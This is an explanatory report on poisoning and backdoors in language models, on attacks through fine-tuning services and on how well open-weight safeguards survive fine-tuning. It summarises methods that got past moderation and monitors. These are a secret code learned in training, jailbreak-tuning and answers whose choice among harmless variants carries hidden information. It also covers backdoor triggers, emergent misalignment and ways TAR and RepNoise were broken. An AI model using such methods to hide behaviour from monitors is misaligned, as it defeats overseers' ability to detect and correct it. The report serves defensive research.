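These results show that a harmful backdoor can survive clean training, at least in small models, but not that 250 documents would be enough. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the number and the share of poisoned documents were the same at every size. At 0.1%, there were around 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 for the largest model, the rare string worked on just 1.4% of requests. That figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that this attack needs far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack.

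*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning greatly weakened backdoors in software-engineering agents. Later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, preserved what was left of the backdoors and sometimes strengthened it. A developer who tests for a backdoor after fine-tuning would therefore need to test again after reinforcement learning.

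### Getting poison into the data

All these experiments start with the poison already in the dataset, but getting it there may be the hardest part for a real attacker. Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks of the Alan Turing Institute, who co-authored the joint study, wrote that creating 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles would be relatively easy, according to The Independent. But the articles would also have to stay online until someone copies the site for training.

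In an earlier study of this problem, Carlini and others estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and they warned Wikipedia that the timing of its snapshots made it vulnerable. IEEE Spectrum reports that they also notified the providers of ten large datasets, six of which now follow the recommended checks that downloaded files match the originals. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack.

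Attackers can also plant text on public discussion pages, such as comment sections, which Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude are a feasible route into training data. Their paper, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, presents a method to estimate how much planted text survives the web crawl and the cleaning that developers do afterwards.

### Filtering, detection and clean training

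A developer can try to remove the poison before training. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for collections of images with captions, caught 98.4% of poisoned examples on average and wrongly removed 5.4% of clean ones. If a text filter did equally well, it would leave about four of 250 poisoned documents, far too few to create the gibberish backdoor. But an attacker who knew about the filter could plant 16,000 documents to get about 250 past it. *TraceGuard* also failed against some attacks designed to evade it.

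Other filters have done worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three methods of finding unusual text, along with a language model that judged each example. Poison made up about 2% of the data, and most versions of the filters found none of it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) includes tests in which the defender knows exactly how the attack works and what it targets, and concludes that poisoning can survive filters that examine the data.

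Defenders can instead look for a backdoor in the finished model. This is difficult because they don't know the trigger and usually have no clean copy of the model to compare it with. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides poisoned models for testing detectors under these conditions. Some of the models had side effects that could reveal the poisoning, such as unusual scores on tests of truthfulness or a general vulnerability to jailbreaks.

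Developers can weaken a backdoor without knowing its trigger by continuing to train the model on clean data, but this works slowly. In the Pythia experiments, the backdoor faded over thousands of clean training steps, and the rate depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment, limit its permissions and ask a person to approve risky commands. These measures can stop a harmful command whatever triggered it, but they would not stop a chatbot from giving bad advice.

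### The joint study and the decision to publish

The paper's list of contributions shows how the institutions divided the work. Ed Chapman of the Alan Turing Institute and Xander Davies of UK AISI and Oxford ran the experiments that led to the central hypothesis. Javier Rando of Anthropic and ETH Zurich designed and ran the 72 large training runs, with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, including Carlini, who had left Google DeepMind. Alexandra Souly of UK AISI did most of the work on Pythia and fine-tuning. The Pythia experiments ran on a publicly funded British supercomputer. Other Turing researchers ran further experiments and helped analyse the results, and Robert Kirk of UK AISI led the writing.

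Government researchers rarely have the means to train dozens of language models from scratch, so Anthropic's involvement made a much larger test possible. UK AISI also wrote the paper with a company whose safeguards it tests. Such ties are generally a reason to read results with care, but this result is unwelcome to every developer that trains on web text, including Anthropic.

The team published the study as a preprint in October 2025. They had trained most of the models themselves, so there was no product to fix and no single developer to warn. The exception was GPT-3.5-turbo, and the paper's ethics statement doesn't mention notifying OpenAI. The team described their methods but withheld code and data that might help an attacker.

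The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* that it wanted to encourage developers to protect their models. Anthropic argued that publicity should help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to commit to their documents first and defenders can then inspect both the data and the trained model. It also argued that attackers lack a reliable way to get documents into the training data, and that knowing how many they need doesn't solve this.

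The argument about who moves first depends on defenders being able to find the poison, and the filters tested in 2026 give only limited reason to think they can. The team could also point out that it had not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic later training. A year later, Hu and colleagues demonstrated one and released their code.

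## Attacks through fine-tuning services

A fine-tuning service trains a company's model on whatever a customer uploads, as long as the upload passes a check. This gives an attacker an easier way to influence a model than poisoning the developer's own training data, which requires getting text past a web crawler and several filters. In 2023, researchers used OpenAI's service to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Companies have since improved their checks, researchers have found ways around them, and OpenAI is now closing its service.

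### How the service works

The customer uploads examples, each with a request and the answer the model should give. The company trains the model on its own servers and lets the customer use the result through an API, but keeps the weights. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, fine-tuning lets customers write shorter prompts, train on private data without repeating it in every request, or get a small, cheap model to do one job well. In reinforcement fine-tuning, described in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies a program that scores the model's answers. The attacks below all use ordinary fine-tuning.

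Suppose example i has the system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions to the model), the user's message uᵢ and the desired answer aᵢ. The company starts from the weights θ and looks for the change Δθ that minimises

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Fine-tuning trains the model to make the customer's answers as probable as possible. Nothing in this objective rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests, so a company that wants to preserve refusals has to add something to the training data or procedure.

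The company can check for abuse by screening the training data, testing the finished model, and filtering requests and answers once the model is in use. In March 2025, Microsoft did the first two on its Azure cloud service. It cancelled a fine-tuning job if the data contained harmful content above a set severity, and tested each finished model for harmful answers before the customer could deploy it.

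### Ten examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own computers. They worked at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM and Stanford. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst grade:

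| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| 10 examples of obedience, none openly harmful | 0% to 87.3% | 0% to 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary dataset | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

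The starting rates differ because the team used a different system prompt with each dataset.

The last two rows matter most to honest customers, who could lose much of a model's safety training without noticing. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its earlier training, or that training it to be helpful may weaken its refusals. In a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the researchers point out that they never trained the models on many of the harmful tasks they tested. They concluded that fine-tuning had removed the guardrails and revealed behaviour the models already had.

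OpenAI's screening did not stop any of these jobs. The team ran the 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's separate moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4 flagged all 100, so better screening was possible. However, GPT-4 did not flag the examples of obedience. The team told OpenAI about its findings before publishing the paper as a preprint, and released code to repeat the experiments.

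### Hidden training data

OpenAI's screening had improved by the time of *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei and colleagues, 2024). When the team, from Berkeley and MIT, uploaded an openly harmful dataset to fine-tune GPT-4, OpenAI's system flagged 99% of it and rejected the job. The team then taught GPT-4 a new code and trained it on harmful requests and answers written in that code. The training used 20,000 harmless examples to teach the code and 317 harmful ones, along with examples of refusals.

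The attack got past all three checks. OpenAI's screening accepted the data. The fine-tuned model refused all 520 harmful requests in plain English, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test. When the team encoded the same requests, 99.4% of the answers were harmful once decoded, compared with 0.6% for the original GPT-4. A monitor based on the original GPT-4 flagged only 4.2% of the encoded answers.

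The fine-tuned model was less capable when using the code than GPT-4 is in English, though it still beat Llama 2 70B, a large open-weight model, on a question-answering test. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not learn the code properly. Halawi and colleagues expected such attacks to become more powerful as models improve. But monitors also improve, and a later model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could decode the messages.

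The team had early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning through OpenAI's external red-teaming programme and gave the company more than 90 days' notice before publication. At the time, OpenAI offered GPT-4 fine-tuning only to trusted commercial partners, so the public could not use the attack. The paper appeared at ICML in 2024.

### Jailbreak-tuning

FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, found that an attacker does not need a secret code. In its method, jailbreak-tuning, the attacker adds a jailbreak to the harmful training examples and then uses the same jailbreak on the finished model. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jailbreak-Tuning* on five OpenAI models (up to GPT-4.1), three of Google's Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. The datasets typically contained about 5,000 examples, of which 100 were harmful.

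The researchers scored the answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 means a willing, specific and convincing answer. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after fine-tuning on plain harmful examples. Adding an innocent-looking instruction about style to the same examples raised its score to 0.7 or more, and adding the strongest jailbreaks brought nearly every model close to 1. With several strong jailbreaks but no fine-tuning, Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed below 0.6 and the other models below 0.5.

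An average fine-tuning job cost $50 and took one and a half to four hours. Three of the four OpenAI models the team checked scored about as well as before on a general knowledge test, while GPT-4.1 mini scored worse. In experiments on two small open-weight models, as few as ten harmful examples could remove almost all refusals.

The score measures how willing and useful an answer appears, not whether it is correct. The results therefore show that the refusals were gone, but they are weaker evidence of what a criminal could do with the answers. Murphy and colleagues concluded from the results that before a company offers fine-tuning, it should test what the model can do without safeguards and show that even then it could not cause severe harm. The team released its datasets and evaluation tools. The main text doesn't mention notifying the three companies.

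### Why item-by-item checks fail

Davies, Winsor and colleagues, from UK AISI and Oxford, argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) that no filter will be enough to stop these attacks if it judges each training example, or each exchange with the finished model, separately. They call such filters pointwise. If an honest customer could have produced the same example or exchange as an attacker, the filter must either allow it from both or block it from both. An attack made entirely of such examples or exchanges will therefore pass any filter that honest customers can tolerate.

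They built such an attack by training a model to convey a harmful answer through the natural variation in its harmless ones. Each question and answer looks normal, and the evidence appears only in the relationship between questions and answers across many pairs, so a filter that checks one pair at a time cannot detect it. If the model can choose between four equally acceptable answers, its choice carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, enough to indicate one option in a four-way multiple-choice question.

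The team tested two versions on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 345 harmful multiple-choice questions about explosive devices and copyright violation. They repeated each question with the options in different orders to make 1,035 training examples, and OpenAI's screening accepted them. They then added two monitors of their own, which looked for violations of OpenAI's rules and for anything suspicious. These are the shares of new questions that GPT-4o answered correctly without being blocked:

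| Attack | Explosives, no monitor | Explosives, both monitors | Copyright, no monitor | Copyright, both monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues, first version | 98.4% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Davies and colleagues, second version | 98.4% | 82.0% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Halawi and colleagues, first code | 62.3% | 16.4% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Halawi and colleagues, second code | 90.2% | 34.4% | 94.9% | 23.1% |

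The coded messages gave themselves away by looking strange, while the new attack mostly passed.

A score near 100% means that GPT-4o could pass on what it knew, because the team kept only questions on which several models, including GPT-4o, already agreed about the answer. The scores don't measure how dangerous the information was. The attacker also had to supply the four options, which is very different from asking for a full set of instructions. Davies and colleagues sketch an extension to free text but do not test it, and they say other attacks are more practical.

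### Whether the assumptions hold

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that companies allow some harmless requests that contain harmful text. OpenAI's published rules for its models permitted requests to translate, summarise or classify such text. A company could forbid these requests, but then a moderator could not use the model to sort abusive messages, and an assistant might stop working whenever a web page contained something unpleasant.

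Banning harmful text from the training data would not be enough to stop the attack. When the team trained GPT-4o on ordinary general-knowledge questions, the attack still worked on harmful ones. With both monitors running, the first version scored 96.7% on explosives and 69.2% on copyright, and the second scored 78.7% and 71.8%. But some training examples in the first version contained odd answers that a filter might detect.

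The second assumption is that a model has several normal ways to answer the same kind of request. This is easy to satisfy because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A company could rewrite every answer before the customer sees it, which would remove differences in wording but not in content. The attacker would have far fewer variations to use in a narrow product that returns only "yes" or "no".

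Both assumptions are realistic for a general-purpose service, and the argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to a company that examines many items together, tests the finished model in other ways or restricts who can be a customer. The paper's newer title, *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, makes this narrower claim clear. The team published the method as a preprint and withheld the questions about explosives. It is unclear from the main text whether they told OpenAI first.

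### Accidental damage

Qi and colleagues had shown that ordinary data can weaken a model, but not which properties of the data are responsible. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, a study first called *Accidental Misalignment*, looked for those properties. The team, which included a researcher from FAR.AI, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets and attacked each resulting model with three automated jailbreak methods:

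| Training data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% |
| Electrical engineering | 20.0% |
| Alpaca | 20.4% |
| Legal | 21.7% |
| Cyber security | 21.7% |
| First harmful dataset | 42.5% |
| Second harmful dataset | 61.7% |

The ordinary datasets did little damage. The detailed results imply 80 test prompts, so the largest increase from any of these datasets under a single attack, five percentage points, amounts to four prompts. Alpaca raised the rate by only 1.6 points here, but raised Llama-2's harmfulness rate by 15.8 points in the 2023 study. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different models, tests and training methods. Pandey's team trained a small set of added weights and stopped at a fixed level of error, while Qi's team updated all of Llama-2's weights. Qi's team also found that larger training steps generally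 made the damage worse, so customers can probably avoid some of it by using smaller steps.

Across the datasets, attacks succeeded more often when the training answers were longer and less varied in vocabulary, and when the requests were more negative in tone and more varied in vocabulary. Toxic language in either the requests or the answers was also associated with higher success. Readability and the similarity between request and answer were not significantly related to success.

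These correlations are a weak basis for advice because they rest on six datasets, two of them deliberately harmful, and the properties overlap. For example, answers in the most damaging dataset averaged 374 tokens, compared with 56 in Alpaca, but that doesn't mean that fine-tuning on long, harmless answers is dangerous.

Pandey and colleagues looked for causes using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, in this case the change in the model's internal states during training. For toxic requests, this change accounted for 0.82 of a total effect of 0.88. For toxic answers, they report a direct effect of 0.84 that bypasses this step, but with a p-value of 0.59, it could easily be due to chance.

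Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can also make it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced this in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models. The models learned the task before they became misaligned, so a customer may avoid the problem by stopping training early.

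### Defences

Screening training data weakens attacks even when it fails to detect them, because attackers have to dilute their harmful examples to get past it. Google's Vertex AI service did not screen training data when Murphy and colleagues tested it, so they could compare a dataset of only harmful examples with one containing 2%. The undiluted data made Gemini 1.5 Flash about 50 percentage points more harmful than the diluted data did. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points because the diluted attack already worked so well. Screening also blocks honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, customers complain that the company rejected harmless files as unsafe without explaining why.

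A company can also mix its own safety data, which pairs harmful requests with refusals, into whatever the customer uploads. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones cut the harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 250 to the Alpaca dataset cut it from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further. The rate stayed above the original model's in every case. The method also does not stop an attacker who makes the harmful behaviour depend on a signal, such as a secret code. Halawi and colleagues included refusals in their own attack data because these helped the fine-tuned model pass a safety test.

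Backdoors are the main weakness of testing before release. Qi's team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with a trigger and 100 refusals without it. The resulting model gave answers of the most harmful grade to 4.2% of test requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it. The tests can also reject harmless fine-tuning jobs. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had once produced an acceptable model now produced one that failed. A reply said that OpenAI had changed its system to prevent this.

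A more thorough test has an AI agent investigate each fine-tuned model. According to *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), such an agent caught 56.2% of malicious jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. It could detect attacks that used secret codes but had trouble with subtle accidental damage. If one job in 1,000 is malicious, a company with 100,000 jobs would catch 56 of the 100 malicious jobs but also flag 999 harmless ones. Only about one flagged job in 19 would be malicious, so the company would need people or further tests to check the flagged jobs.

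Halawi's team also asked the fine-tuned GPT-4 to classify its own coded answers, and it flagged 99.2% of them as harmful. An attacker who expected this check could train the model to label them harmless. The team suggested looking for signs of harmful content in the model's internal states instead, but could not test this without access to GPT-4's weights.

Checks on customers don't require the company to recognise an attack. If a model is far more capable than open-weight ones, Halawi and colleagues recommend that companies offer fine-tuning only to trusted partners and monitor how those partners use it. None of these studies measured how many attackers this would stop. Anthropic has complained about fraudulent accounts in distillation campaigns, which suggests that sign-up checks need to be strict.

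Monitoring across many interactions is the most direct answer to the argument about pointwise filters, but little evidence supports it so far. Davies and colleagues showed that GPT-4o mini could learn up to nine harmless answers for each option with little loss of accuracy. This would make the pattern harder to find, but they did not run a detector to measure how much harder. An attacker could also hide the pattern in unrelated data.

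### What the companies offer now

OpenAI is ending self-service fine-tuning. It closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the remaining customers can't start new jobs after 6 January 2027, though their existing models will run until the company retires the base models. The notice gives no reason, so it is unclear whether misuse played a part. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer wrote that only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were still open to fine-tuning, which would mean OpenAI had already stopped offering its strongest models for fine-tuning.

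Unlike OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still let business customers fine-tune their models, Gemini through Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, according to a 2026 blog post by the software company Tessl. In FAR.AI's 2025 tests, Bedrock screened training data and Vertex AI did not, but Google may have changed this since. OpenAI's former customers can also fine-tune an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company sees the data, the finished model or its answers.

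## Keeping open-weight models safe against fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning can reject a dataset, test the finished model or close a customer's account. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after release. Attackers can train the model on any data they like, start again from a fresh copy if an attempt fails, and use the result without being monitored. They are limited only by the resistance the developer built into the model and the cost of further training.

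Tamper resistance is how well a model's safety properties survive deliberate further training. It always has a limit, because an attacker with enough money could train a dangerous model from scratch. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of what the original training cost. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares such limits to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, and a claim about a model should also specify the attacker's tools and effort.

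The defence also has to leave the model useful. A developer could stop every attack by overwriting the weights with noise, but that would destroy the model's ordinary abilities too. Researchers therefore measure both dangerous and ordinary abilities, before and after an attack.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa's team, from Lapis Labs, the Center for AI Safety and several American universities, developed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It attacks the model over and over during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks achieve less. If θ stands for the weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR looks for the θ that minimises

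λ₁ × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

E means the average over simulated attacks. L_TR is low if the model is still safe after an attack, and L_retain is low if the model handles ordinary text as it did before. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each aim counts.

The team starts with a simpler safeguard, which pushes the model's internal states towards random values when it reads dangerous text. They then fine-tune a copy of the model on such text, updating its weights 64 times, and calculate what change would make the attacked copy safer. They apply that change to the original and repeat the procedure 750 times. The calculation is a shortcut because it ignores how changing the original would alter the attack itself, but an exact calculation may not be feasible.

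The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When the team rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction errors large, it learned to make them spike in the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. The team got better results by rewarding high entropy, which means that the attacked model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens when predicting dangerous text.

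They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to weapons but not hazardous itself. A model that guesses gets 25% right. The table shows accuracy before and after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. RMU is an earlier method that also disrupts the model's internal states but does not train against simulated attacks.

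| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks (average) | RMU after attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cyber security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

TAR reduced accuracy on general knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss many developers would refuse to accept. A second version, meant to protect refusals, was much less effective. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

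### The durability retest

Xiangyu Qi, who had led the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, retested TAR and RepNoise with colleagues at Princeton and Google, including Carlini. RepNoise makes the model's internal states look like noise when it processes harmful questions and answers. Both defences were built on Meta's Llama models, and only the Princeton authors ran the tests on Llama, according to a note on the paper's first page.

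The team kept to the threat models in the original papers. They used the released models and code, reproduced the published numbers, and then changed one detail at a time.

The first detail was random variation between runs. The RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (the size of each update to the weights), the best run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. For TAR, the original paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised biosecurity accuracy to about 45%. Over five runs, each attack's best result was above 60%. An attacker can run all five and keep the best, so the average is a poor measure of security.

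They then replaced the original training program with the standard one from Hugging Face, and the attacks became more reliable. They also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the first few updates were so large that they seem to have wrecked the model. Attackers can avoid this by starting with small updates and increasing them gradually, a routine practice called warm-up. The original tests had used at most 30 steps of warm-up. With 100 steps, and a gradual reduction in the size of the updates afterwards, the attack consistently recovered most of the lost knowledge. Tamirisa's team had chosen the entropy objective to prevent this kind of early breakdown, but the released model still seems to have depended on it. Much as with Sabre, the defence had disrupted the attacker's optimisation without removing the weakness.

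The results also depended on the format of the questions. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on biosecurity questions in the standard format. When the team put the same questions into Llama's chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full answers, the score rose above 45% without any fine-tuning. A newer version did not have this fault but was oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

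Part of the problem was that the original paper averaged its results over 28 attacks. Only two of them used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and needs little compute. Both the original team and Qi's team found that LoRA largely broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is about 28%, which makes the defence look excellent even though any attacker who picks one of those two methods can defeat it.

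The most damaging evidence against these defences came from fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning a model protected with RepNoise on 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning a model protected with TAR on biology text it was supposed to remember largely restored the knowledge that TAR was meant to remove. That text could not have taught the model the missing facts, so they must still have been in the weights.

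The exchange with the original researchers went much better than the one over Sabre. Qi's team contacted both groups to confirm that it had rebuilt their methods correctly, and tested the newer TAR model at the request of Tamirisa and colleagues. The team released its code, and its paper appeared at ICLR in 2025. Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In a later version of their paper, which cites the retest and thanks several members of Qi's team, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

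The choice of random seed can still change which defence looks better in a published comparison. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) originally compared RepNoise with another defence, BECON, using one seed. RepNoise looked much better in one test, with a harmfulness score of 9.6 against BECON's 34.3. With two other seeds, RepNoise scored 46.2 and 42.2, while BECON stayed near 33.

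### Longer attacks and shared tests

Better tests of this kind still don't specify how long the attacker trains. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, examined 15 defences and sorted them by their intended effect on the attack. Some are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while others let it learn but are meant to make its general ability collapse at the same time. For example, CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

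The authors, three of whom work at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, argue that all 15 defences share a weakness. Each protects the model against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated fine-tuning run. The developer must set this limit before release, and the attacker can then exceed it.

They tested six of the defences on four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attack was ordinary fine-tuning, with three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. They ran it at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. A judge model scored the answers to new harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

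Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in every run, by 0.372 on average. After three passes through the data at the highest learning rate, all six defended Llama-3.1 models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

Results on the other models were more mixed. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs, but the smallest increase was only 0.022, so the rise doesn't mean that every attack succeeded. A defence called VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on Zephyr, one of the four models. But before any attack, VAA had already cut Zephyr's score on general ability tests from 0.664 to 0.425, which is a large loss. On Qwen3 with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.241 by the end, but general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker was left with a weak model.

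Zloczower and colleagues varied only the length of the attack and did not adapt it to any defence, so a determined attacker could probably do better. They also ran each setting only once, on one dataset. The retest of RepNoise and TAR is a reason to be cautious about exact numbers from single runs, but hardly a reason to doubt a pattern that appears in most of the 72.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) takes the opposite approach by strengthening the simulated attacker during training. This may make a real attack harder, but the attacker still sees the model before choosing how long to train it.

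Researchers have also started to build common tests, so that teams no longer choose which attacks their own defences are tested against. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering attack. FAR.AI lists the benchmark among its research, and some of the team also worked on the study of accidental damage from fine-tuning. They presented it in August 2026 at KDD, a data-mining conference. *TamperTest*, a second benchmark, measures safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after. This would reveal defences that only delay an attack, and attacks that work for a while before ruining the model.

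### Filtering the training data

A model may still contain knowledge that a safeguard was supposed to remove, so a developer can instead try never to teach it that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. They worked at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), UK AISI and the University of Oxford.

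Their filter has two stages, because a careful check of hundreds of millions of documents would cost too much:

1. A program looks for words from a list of technical terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms. About 91.6% of the main training documents pass at this stage.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to contain the unwanted knowledge. It removes those above a set threshold, and keeps, for example, a harmless news story that mentions pathogens.

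The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. Biology papers are also easier to filter out than poisoned data, because biologists don't disguise their papers.

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The strongest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged, which made up 8.4% of the main training data. A weaker version used the second stage for the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialist material. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so any difference came from the content.

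O'Brien and colleagues measured the knowledge with the biosecurity questions from WMDP. A program that always chose the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they presented each answer separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. Their scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology did not appear to fall overall.

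The team then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes dangerous text. The team left TAR out of the comparison, partly because Qi's retest and another study had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly.

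This is the strongest result of its kind, but the attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in the model's original training, and took around 17 hours on two graphics processors. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the likely cost at $200. It adds that nobody has rigorously studied how the number of steps an attacker needs changes with model size, so the figure of 10,000 steps may not apply to a frontier model.

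Filtering fails if the attacker supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one, because they could still use facts they had not learned in training. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, so the team combined it with filtering. This combination did better against several attacks, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and put the information in the prompt.

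The team points out that someone who can find the right paper may not need a model to read it. This is less reassuring when the model can search by itself and combine many papers into a plan. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also argues that fine-tuning is too narrow a test for open-weight models, since people who run them can alter prompts or internal states with far fewer resources.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to go further by training models on false biology, but the false documents often improved the models' scores on the dangerous subject, perhaps because they made the models more familiar with biology in general. The team published this failure with its other results, and released its code, its data and both filtered and unfiltered models. It had trained the models itself, so it had no other developer to warn.

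Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can remove specialist facts about viruses without much effect on the rest of the model. Removing the ability to write a threatening letter would be much harder, because writing one takes only ordinary vocabulary and some knowledge of people.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and test what an attacker could then do with it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous areas. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model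 browse the web. For cyber security, they trained it to solve hacking-competition puzzles in a coding environment.

The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below the company's threshold for High capability in both areas. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the threshold, even with OpenAI's own training methods. OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

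Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method: the non-profit research organisations METR and SecureBio, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, which led to new experiments and clearer reporting. The decision to release remained with OpenAI.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), from the month before OpenAI's test, found no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously tested them after removing the safeguards. OpenAI's test avoids a problem with TAR and competing defences, because its conclusion doesn't depend on the model resisting fine-tuning. FAR.AI recommended the same kind of test to companies that offer fine-tuning services.

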